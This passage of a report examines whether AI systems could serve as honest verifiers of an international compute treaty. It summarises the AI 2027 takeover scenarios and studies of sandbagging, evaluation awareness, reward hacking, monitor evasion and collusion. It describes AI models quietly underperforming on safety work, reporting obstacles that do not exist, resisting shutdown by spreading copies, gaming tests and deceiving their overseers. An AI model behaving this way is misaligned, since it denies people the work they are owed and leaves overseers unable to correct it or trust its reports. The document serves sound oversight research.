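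Even an accidental error by the verifier could do lasting damage. States usually clear up a misunderstanding by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation. Fujimoto and Benz, writing about weapons, point out that an AI's error may have no convincing explanation, and that nobody can guarantee it won't happen again. American officials would face the same difficulty if a verifier wrongly accused China of a secret training run.

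### What the verifier could do, and why

Of the things a misaligned verifier could do, passing a violation requires the least motive. A verifier trained to please its graders might learn that clean reports cause no complaints, and it would then pass the divided run even if it had no preference about China, the United States or the treaty. A verifier could also pass the run more deliberately because it had an interest in the run itself, for example if it favoured the AI system that the run would produce.

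Either way, the verifier risks little. A clean report rarely prompts anyone to look again, and if someone later finds the violation, the AI will seem incapable rather than dishonest. The risk rises when evidence outside the verifier's control could contradict its report. If it passed the 50,000-chip site despite the 30 unexplained megawatts, it might soon face questions, because an official can read the power meter. It could pass the divided run more safely, since it may be the only one to have compared the two firms' code.

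A verifier would need a more specific motive to invent a violation. It could classify the 20,000 chatbot chips as a secret training run, but it would gain from this only if the agreement blocked something it wanted. An AI that valued faster AI development, or control over more chips, might be better off if the agreement collapsed. A political faction that wanted to leave the treaty has a more obvious motive, so invented violations seem more likely to come from sabotage than from the AI's own aims.

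A false alarm also gives inspectors a reason to visit the site. If China grants them managed access, they can check what the 20,000 chips are doing, and a verifier that raised several false alarms would lose its credibility. The deception is more likely to work if China refuses access to protect legitimate secrets, or if governments have to act before anyone can visit.

Fujimoto and Benz describe a case where there was no time for a visit. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov to notify the leadership, which could have launched a counterattack. He distrusted the system and correctly declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov might have found it harder to overrule an AI that could answer each of his doubts with a fluent argument. Officials who suspected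 a data centre would at least have days or weeks to investigate.

To leak secrets, a verifier needs a recipient as well as a motive. For a sabotaged verifier, the obvious recipient is its builder. A verifier acting for itself would need somebody to trade with, or other copies of itself that could use the information. In *AI 2027*, some copies of an AI run on secure government computers and are specially trained to keep secrets, but they have hidden ways of passing those secrets to the other copies.

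How much information a misaligned verifier could leak depends mostly on the channel. Daily verdicts limited to three possible answers would leak very little, and a verifier that used them as a code would have to give some wrong answers. A written explanation of several pages could hide much more in its choice of words. If the verifier also guarded the cluster's network, it could leak the laboratory's code just by failing to stop a thief.

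The verifier could also mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing which evidence they see. The evidence in the file on the Chinese site conflicts. Officials would be more inclined to close the file if the summary opened with the unchanged satellite images and left the former employee's account of a second project to an appendix, and more inclined to ask for an inspection if it opened with that account.

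A misaligned verifier could mislead the readers of its summary by leaving out evidence, even if every statement in the summary were true. Almost any preference about the outcome would be motive enough, although the AI would need a good sense of what its readers find persuasive. Checking the statements one by one would not reveal the omissions. Someone would have to compare the summary with the full file, but the secretariat gave that file to an AI because it was so long. Misleading readers this way would be harder if officials drew random items from the file themselves, or if every summary had to follow a fixed form.

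The greater worries are probably that a misaligned verifier would let violations pass or report evidence selectively. It would need little motive to do either, and neither produces an accusation that inspectors could disprove.

### What a clean report is worth

A clean report loses much of its value long before anyone is sure the verifier is misaligned. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance, before the inspection, that the two firms are sharing a run. The verifier detects 95 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of innocent cases.

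Among 1,000 such cases, each with its own verifier, 100 would involve a violation, and the verifiers would miss 5 of them. They would correctly clear 882 of the 900 innocent cases. Of the resulting 887 clean reports, 5 would be wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of a violation from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

If there is also a 20 per cent chance that a verifier reports "clean" whatever it finds, 20 of the 100 violations go to such a verifier and pass automatically. The honest verifiers miss 5 per cent of the remaining 80, or another 4. About 886 of the innocent cases also pass. So 24 of roughly 910 clean reports are wrong, and a clean report lowers the chance of a violation only to about 2.6 per cent.

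The general rule is easiest to state in odds. A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. After a clean report,

new odds = old odds × P(clean | violation) ÷ P(clean | no violation)

where P(clean | violation) is the probability of a clean report if there is a violation. Let q be the probability that the verifier always reports "clean", d its detection rate when it is honest, and f its false alarm rate when it is honest. Then

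P(clean | violation) = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)

P(clean | no violation) = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)

However skilled the verifier is, P(clean | violation) is at least q, and P(clean | no violation) is at most 1. A clean report can therefore divide the odds of a violation by at most 1/q. If q is 20 per cent, the limit is 5. Even a verifier that made no honest mistakes could only lower the chance of a violation from 10 per cent (odds of 1:9) to about 2.2 per cent (odds of 1:45).

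The table below starts from a 10 per cent chance of a violation and keeps the false alarm rate at 2 per cent.

| Chance that the verifier always reports "clean" (q) | Detection rate when honest | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 95% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 95% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 5.6% |

With q at 20 per cent, raising the detection rate from 95 to 99.9 per cent barely helps, and halving q helps more. If the United States wanted the chance of a violation below 1 per cent, it would need q under about 9 per cent, even with a verifier that never made an honest mistake.

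Repeating the inspection does not remove this limit. A verifier that always reports "clean" would also produce a hundred clean reports, so a hundred clean reports from the same verifier still cannot divide the odds by more than 1/q. Evidence that the verifier cannot influence, such as readings from a separate power meter, can lower the odds further. Whether other verifier AIs can do so depends on how likely they are to fail together.

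The calculation so far has used the same q for cheating and honest states. If states can sabotage the verifier, this overstates how much a clean report should reassure us, because a state that plans to hide a run has more reason to corrupt the verifier than an honest one. Suppose that half of all cheating states sabotage the verifier and no honest state does. The calculation should then use the cheaters' q of 50 per cent, so a clean report can at most halve the odds of a violation. With the other numbers unchanged, it lowers the chance of a violation from 10 per cent to only 5.6 per cent.

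The 20 per cent is only an illustration. Nobody knows the value of q for any real verifier, so two governments could read the same clean report and reasonably disagree about how much it proved. Trials may not settle the disagreement, because a sandbagging verifier with a perfect trial record does as much damage in a real inspection as one that always reports "clean".

In the 1,000 cases with honest verifiers, 95 alarms are correct and 18 are false, so an alarm means an 84 per cent chance of a violation. Suspecting that the verifier always reports "clean" does not make an alarm less believable, because such a verifier never raises one, but suspecting that it invents violations does. If there were a 5 per cent chance that it would report a violation here whatever it found, an alarm would mean only about a 61 per cent chance of a real one. People can often check whether the reported violation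 is real.

### Consensus-1, the treaty AI of *AI 2027*

The best-known depiction of a monitoring system that fails from within is the race ending of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence. It gives its authors' best guesses about what would happen next at each step, and acknowledges that much of it is guesswork. The story is useful because it works out in detail how one failure of oversight could lead to another, ending in a treaty.

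The AI 2027 scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its goals are a mix of drives it acquired in training, such as producing impressive research, and it treats OpenBrain's written principles as rules to get around.

Copies of an older model, Agent-3, read every line of code that Agent-4 writes. They also test it with planted temptations, but the tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well. There are still warning signs. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as though it had been putting effort into doing that work badly. Probes of its internal activity often pick up thoughts about deception and takeover, but they also give false positives,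 and no single sign is conclusive. With DeepCent only two months behind, a committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor Agent-5. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to follow what Agent-5 does, and Agent-4 is colluding with it. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a less capable AI.

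Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system. It builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case and then wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Tests would show a perfect detection rate, even though q is 100 per cent for the one question that matters.

China, now three months behind and frightened by its own experts' arguments that AI is misaligned, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. The American president refuses because his side is winning. In 2028 DeepCent's AI works out what Agent-5 is doing, since it would do the same in its place, and the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons. The Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing, and both countries arm.

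By 2029 America and China each have enough new weapons to make a deal attractive, and their AIs propose one. Both countries will replace their AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, supposedly programmed to want both nations to flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together. Both countries replace their chips under international monitoring.

The deal is a sham, because the AIs have made Consensus-1 a compromise between their own aims. Once installed, it has no rival. It waits while people come to trust it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

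This can happen even if neither country cheats. The inspectors would correctly confirm that the agreed AI is replacing the old ones. The sealed hardware described earlier wouldn't detect the problem either, because a certificate can show which model is running but not what the model's goals are.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the basic idea could remove the need for trust or goodwill between the two states, provided people had learned how to align superintelligent AI. As the replacement went on, a growing share of each country's computers would be running an AI bound to expose that country's hidden data centres, so cheating would become steadily more dangerous. In the race ending, nobody has learned how to align superintelligent AI, and the states leave the design to the systems they most need protection from.

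The scenario has a second ending, in which the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a new series of models, starting with one whose reasoning people can read. The fourth, Safer-4, is loyal to the Americans who control it. DeepCent's AI is still misaligned, and it secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 tells the White House about the offer. China hears only about a peace treaty. Consensus-1 will enforce both the treaty and the secret deal. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the Communist Party's attempt to suppress mass protests, and the Party loses power. American diplomats had failed to convince China that its AI was misaligned, and their government benefited from the misalignment.

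### A sequel with more competitors

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions of the group's original scenario. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when it is about to be shut down.

Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity. When Chinese hackers try to steal Agent-4, it lets them succeed and covers their tracks. In China, the stolen copy works with DeepCent's misaligned AI.

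After a whistleblower reveals OpenBrain's suspicions, the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's mostly aligned model, to test each other. Officials isolate the copies doing the testing so they can't collude with other copies, and the models run hundreds of tests in a week. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging entries from its logs, and draws attention to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's record. Human scientists find the results ambiguous.

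The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway, judging it more likely than not to be misaligned. In China, DeepCent's AI encourages experts to question the tests, and many lean towards thinking Washington rejected Agent-4 because it would not serve American ambitions.

Agent-4 survives by spreading copies of itself, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it. With the world close to war, the leading AIs agree that DeepCent's AI will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter for the United States and its allies. They design a new Consensus-1 to enforce both this bargain and a public arms control treaty. Until enough of the new chips exist, governments rely on the cruder methods of shutting down most AI data centres and cutting the fast connections between chips. Humanity survives this time but loses three-quarters of space to DeepCent's AI and Agent-4.

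In the scenario, leaders accept Consensus-1 because they believe the treaty is much narrower than it is, because the AIs are intelligent enough to trick them easily, and because the main alternative is war. Real negotiators might be wary of an AI they did not understand, but they could still be in a hurry and short of alternatives.

Consensus-1's appearance in both stories does not make it more likely, because the sequel's author took the idea from *AI 2027*. The author tried other endings, which ran into problems, and does not know whether Consensus-1's return reflects reality or a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo thinks the sequel's events are a little too fast and too optimistic, although he says that similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He also concedes that Agent-4 gave up too easily in the original slowdown ending.

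### Which assumptions carry the story

Most of the plot depends on speed. Agent-5 escapes control because its abilities far exceed its monitors' within months, while competition with China discourages anyone from waiting. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly while everyone else's stay the same. He expects people to have better defences by then too. His objection would fail if the AIs designing those defences worked together to design them badly, but that would require all the best AIs to be on the same side.

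People disagree about whether misaligned AIs would cooperate with each other. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, considers cooperation between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI implausible because one is much more powerful than the other and negotiating would be difficult. Gatlen also suspects that Agent-4 would hesitate to build Agent-5 without being sure that it would share Agent-4's values. The slowdown ending partly answers the point about power by giving the stronger AI a larger share. In the sequel, the AIs trust Consensus-1 because they designed it. They must therefore have largely solved the alignment problem that their makers couldn't, since otherwise Consensus-1 would be as dangerous to them as to anyone else.

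Some readers accept almost all of the forecast. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives only its author's views, says that the deaths of nearly all humans within six years would be consistent with the author's best guess, and puts the loss of control mostly in 2028. The essay adds another opinion but no observations. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and they thought the progress they described for 2027 could go about five times slower or faster. According to the sequel, 2027 was the year the team considered most likely for superhuman AI, not its median forecast.

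A compute agreement could fail in some of the same ways without superintelligence or a secret bargain. The verifier would only have to recognise the secretariat's exercises and behave differently in a real inspection. Researchers can look for this behaviour in current models.

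## Do today's AI systems report honestly when they test or monitor?

Researchers have tested how well current models find faults and how honestly they report them. They can measure skill by planting a fault and checking whether the model finds it. Honesty is harder to measure, because a model may behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test.

None of these experiments had a model judge whether a state or a rival company was keeping an agreement. Most tested models that were writing code or doing research, so they give only indirect evidence about how the secretariat's verifier would behave.

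### How often AI auditors find planted faults

Of the tasks AIs already carry out, alignment auditing is probably the closest to a treaty inspection. The auditor questions a model or examines its internal workings to look for goals or behaviors that its developers did not intend. To measure the auditor's skill, researchers train a known fault into a model and check whether the auditor finds it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built three auditing agents around the time of Claude 4. One holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, and it found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Another writes and runs its own tests for a particular behaviour, and 88 per cent of those tests measured the behaviour they were meant to. The third had the more open-ended task of finding the root cause of a deliberately misaligned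 model's behaviour, and it succeeded 10 to 13 per cent of the time, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*.

AI auditors seem to do better when told what to look for, though these tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. An AI verifier would probably handle "Do these two firms share training code?" better than "Is anything wrong at this site?" But a state that wants to cheat will prefer a violation that nobody has thought to ask about.

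*AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, used to compare 13 sets of auditing tools given to AI investigators. The investigators did best with tools that question a model from outside, using varied prompts written by a second model. This is mildly good news for an agreement that requires testing finished models, since a laboratory could let an inspector question a model without handing over its weights. The result is less informative about reading code and logs, which is most of the work of checking a declared run.

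The most informative of these tests also measured what a human reviewer adds. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two versions without this training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for the other two.

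Without Bowman, the automated auditor would have exposed only one of the three. It had marked almost every incriminating transcript correctly, but its overall report omitted this evidence, and its average scores barely reflected it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if ordinary transcripts score 3 out of 10 for concern, and 21 of the 2,100 transcripts show open sabotage and score 9, the average is 3.06, too close to 3 for anyone to notice. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

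The secretariat's verifier could fail in the same way. It might flag the one message among several million log entries that reveals the divided run, then leave that message out of its summary. Washington would get a false clean report even though the verifier had no bad intent. Officials would do well to ask for the highest-scoring entries along with the summary.

Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if the two innocent models, which were unusually erratic, had behaved as well as Anthropic's released Claude models. One of the two gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, which is about as close as the experiment comes to treaty verification. Bowman could not substantiate any other clear sabotage by the innocent models, so this incident shows only that such reports can happen. One of the saboteurs, assigned to repair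 a crashing safety monitor, disabled its detection and announced that it was fixed, so the monitor would have reported "clean" for any input.

The experiment's main limit is that the saboteur models had not been trained to hide. Treutlein and colleagues left harder cases for later: models that do slightly worse work than they could, models trained to conceal their aims, and models that notice when they are being audited. A state that tampered with a verifier would presumably want it to do all three.

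### Cheating for a better score

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used shortcuts that the task did not allow.

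The result depends almost entirely on how one scores the cheating:

- Counting each attempt to cheat as a failure gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Throwing out those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remains for the longest tasks.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

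METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

A trial of a verifier could run into the same trouble. Suppose the trial has 100 practice cases, each with a violation. The verifier finds 60 of the violations by inspecting the evidence, identifies another 20 by getting hold of the answers, and misses 20. Its detection rate is 60 per cent if the secretariat counts the cheating as failure, 75 per cent if it excludes the cases where the verifier cheated, and 80 per cent if it counts them as successes. A real inspection has no answer key, and nobody knows how many of those 20 violations the verifier could have found without cheating. The secretariat would also have to notice the cheating.

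Sol cheated on scored software tasks, and METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model does this. This does not show that Sol would lie about what it found in a Chinese laboratory, but a verifier that had learned to give answers its graders rate highly would have a similar fault.

METR found the openness of Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. METR adds that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Finding out whether they had would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a test before release does not provide. The June evaluation took place under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says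 this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the arrangement as formal oversight. A state verifying a laboratory in a rival country would need better terms.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran models from many developers through 25 scenarios that tempted them to exploit the scoring instead of doing the assigned task. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, gives cheating rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The rates were 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

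Models with public weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. This is awkward for a treaty because both states would want to hold the verifier's weights. Gray Swan also measured how easily disguised instructions in the material a model reads can take control of it. A laboratory would attempt this by planting text in its code. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 94.3 per cent for an open Nvidia model and 2.3 per cent for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. The two governments might have to choose between a verifier they can both examine and one that is hard to manipulate.

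### What improved in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of Sol. In OpenAI's tests, reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did far better than Sol on most measures of honesty and restraint.

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an AI that reviews its commands | 5% | 0% |
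| Looked for a way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

The last row comes from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. This row is the most relevant to a verifier because labelling data truthfully is close to sorting log entries into "consistent with the declaration" and "not consistent". Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of another 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm wrong labels would do. In answering some follow-up questions, though, it repeated its false claims to a person or held back a correction.

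Two of OpenAI's own tests also measure failures that could occur in an inspection. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming checks it had never made. When a task needed a search tool that was not working, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. A verifier that could open only half of the second firm's files should disclose that rather than issue a clean report based on the half it could read.

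OpenAI built some of these tests after it had finished training Astra, so the improvement seems to carry over, at least partly, to situations the model was not trained on. OpenAI cautions that a zero in one test does not show that Astra would stay within every limit elsewhere.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the AI system Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of simulated security exercises when its instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet. When the instructions ruled this out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so AISI is unsure whether it would do the same in the real world. If it would, a treaty should specify which systems the AI verifier may access, and its drafters should expect that even explicit limits will occasionally fail.

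### Good behaviour or a recognised test

METR's warning applies to these results, since a model can show fewer faults because it has fewer or because it is better at recognizing when it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. Researchers usually estimate it by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning.

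At the second-highest effort level, Astra mentioned an evaluation in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and given so much evaluation awareness, it does not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, including the encouraging result on data labels, as substantial evidence either way.

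OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by making the test look like ordinary work. It took 54,218 real coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents, restored each to the point before the agent's last turn, and had Sol and Astra each continue from there. Another model simulated the computer's responses. When OpenAI asked an AI judge to pick out the original session from a pair, the judge chose the Astra simulation 42.6 per cent of the time. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

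In this more realistic setting, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of sessions, more than Sol's 2.8 per cent but far less than in Apollo's tests. On tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is the best evidence that Astra's improvement is real, but it does not account for any suspicions the models did not write down.

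Google's Gemini 4 Argon, like OpenAI's models, shows evaluation awareness. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, one of his detailed reviews of the laboratories' safety documents, Zvi Mowshowitz says that this awareness is much higher in Argon than in earlier Google models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much it affects the results. He quotes Argon explaining that it did not carry out one act of sabotage because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon did the right thing, but its stated reason might not apply in an inspection that it expected nobody to study.

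In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, the training significantly reduced these behaviours but did not eliminate them. OpenAI warned that such training can teach a model to scheme more carefully. Evaluation awareness makes it hard to tell whether this has happened, because a model that recognises a test can hide the behaviour, and the measured rate then falls just as it would if the training had worked.

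Evidence from the newest models is mixed. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new Astra shows more evaluation awareness, is harder to monitor in some tests and more often leaves out obstacles it knows about. But the same model had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's comparison. Whoever designs the trials will need to work out how these findings affect planted violations, the fake breaches that a secretariat might use to test its verifier.

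### Could anyone tell that a verifier was sandbagging?

Researchers need examples of both sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and lack of skill to test whether anyone can tell them apart. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team builds models and a blue team tries to identify which ones are sandbagging. The red team uses password-locking, which trains a model to underperform unless its input contains a secret password. A model counts as sandbagging only if the password raises its score on at least one task by at least 10 percentage points, and the gain must be statistically significant over 100 samples. The red team may also build models that look suspicious but aren't sandbagging, because a blue team that flagged every weak model would not be useful.

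A verifier that found 95 of 100 violations with the password and 80 without it could meet that definition. An official without the password would see only the 80 per cent detection rate. The innocent models matter just as much between states, because accusing China of sabotaging a verifier that was merely mediocre could end the agreement. Password-locking imitates sabotage by a builder quite well, but its designers acknowledge that it is an imperfect stand-in for a model that decides for its own reasons to hold back.

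Another approach is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. A second AI can read that text for signs of bad intent. This works as long as the model writes down its real reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there.

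OpenAI measured how well models can control their chains of thought by giving them instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When the chains of thought were about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. The UK's AISI found that Astra also relies less on written reasoning than Sol does. Without any, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that take under 4 minutes. AISI notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

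OpenAI then tested sandbagging directly. It told both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the accuracy of each fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor built to spot sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. The first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI actually uses caught almost none from either model, whatever their instructions. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

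Astra was instructed to do all of this, so the results show that it can hide sandbagging, but not that it would do so without instruction. Telling Astra about the monitor did not by itself lead it to hide its sandbagging in this test, although the same information made its reasoning less revealing in a different test. The results provide little evidence about q, the chance that a treaty verifier reports "clean" whatever it finds. But they do mean that reading the verifier's chain of thought would be a poor way to show that q is small.

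Monitors did much better against active sabotage. OpenAI instructed Astra to disable safeguards or start unmonitored AI systems while doing a legitimate coding job. A specialised monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt, although OpenAI's regular system sometimes failed to give these attempts its highest priority. Astra also seemed unable to hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so a monitor could find a plan that was too hard for Astra to carry out without writing it down.

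A verifier that tried to leak a laboratory's code or tamper with a power meter would therefore run a real risk of discovery, but one that overlooked the divided run would take no action that a monitor could detect. OpenAI says more generally that actions alone rarely reveal whether poor performance was intentional. Unfortunately for arms control, present monitoring is weakest against the failure that takes the verifier the least effort.

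### Underperformance that nobody asked for

Until recently, most evidence of sandbagging came from models that researchers had trained or told to do it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI staff encountered similar behavior in their daily work. Mowshowitz quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On AI safety tasks, Astra added needless preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. The monitors did not flag this as misalignment. One project was stuck for days, then moved quickly after the researchers switched to another model.

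In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as work on improving AI capabilities, and scored its work against a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the checklist when the task was described as capabilities work and about 10 per cent when it was described as safety research. Sol showed essentially no gap. Most of Astra's gap remained after OpenAI removed the cases where the model had openly refused or had written that it would withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when OpenAI removed every case in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt in its chain of thought.

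In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning explicitly stated a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of safety requests and 0.11 per cent of capabilities requests. The true rates may be higher, because the experiment found underperformance even where the reasoning stated no such decision.

Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds the tasks suspicious and does not want to refuse outright. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, also thinks that safety research resembles the requests that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger a refusal. Much of it does involve attacking or deceiving other AI systems. The researcher Neel Nanda replies that an aligned model would just say it did not want to help. Both can be right, but Nanda's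 point is the one that matters to a government, because officials would know if a verifier refused a job but could mistake quietly poor work for a clean result.

Treaty inspection could easily trigger the same reluctance. A verifier would search a company's private code on behalf of a foreign government, looking for what the company had hidden. A model trained to avoid helping with espionage may be more reluctant to do that than to help with safety research. OpenAI also found that telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, and a treaty secretariat would almost certainly include such an instruction. No experiment has shown this effect in an inspection, but it would be cheap to test by giving a model the same code under two descriptions, one a treaty inspection and the other a routine review.

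Before Astra's release, the UK's AISI tested whether the model would sabotage safety research without prompting and found no instances. The researchers who later noticed the problem knew roughly how long their projects should take and had another model for comparison. Officials who receive a report on a few million log entries don't have a similar sense of what good work would have found.

### What a "low" risk rating covers

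Laboratories also publish overall judgements about their models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk from another model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". Because the earlier rating concerned a single model and the later one is an overall assessment, the change of wording does not establish that Opus 5.5 is less trustworthy than its predecessors. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk is still low, although he disputes another of the company's risk judgements.

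The rating is reassuring about catastrophic harm, but it does not measure how often a model accurately reports what it found. A verifier could damage the agreement by missing a divided run, or burying it in an appendix, without causing any harm that Anthropic would count as catastrophic.

The basis for such ratings can also be disputed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier model's system card, praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits. But it argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, because they rest on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings call into question. The critique does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

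A Chinese official would probably also object that Anthropic's rating depends partly on what one Claude model reports about another. Treutlein and colleagues explain that the company uses existing Claude models to help assess whether new ones are aligned.

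## Would verifier AIs collude, and does using several of them help?

A Claude model that helps assess another Claude model shares much of its training. Verifier AIs could likewise share training with the AIs they inspect or with each other. Suppose the secretariat runs two verifiers on the Chinese firms that each have 25,000 chips, and both issue clean reports. The second report adds evidence only if the second verifier might have caught something the first one missed.

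Two verifiers could both miss a violation because they colluded or because they made the same honest mistake. The US government would receive two clean reports either way, but the remedies differ. Keeping the verifiers apart makes collusion harder but does nothing about blind spots that both acquired in training.

### Who might collude with whom

A verifier and the AI agents that run the Chinese laboratory's cluster have opposed jobs, which makes collusion harder. But the agents can always send the verifier messages, because it has to read the code and logs they write. A verifier limited to three answers would find it harder to reply. Collusion would be easier if the verifier and the agents came from the same model family and so had similar aims, or if the same verifier came back every month. Wiping the verifier's memory between visits would make it forget past favours, although the agents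 could leave reminders in the files.

Copies of one model share all of their training, so if one copy has a hidden aim, the others probably have it too. They might be able to collude without communicating. If two copies both wanted to approve the divided run, each could predict that the other would approve it. Copies would have less reason to cooperate if each cared only about its own score, since one might then gain by exposing another.

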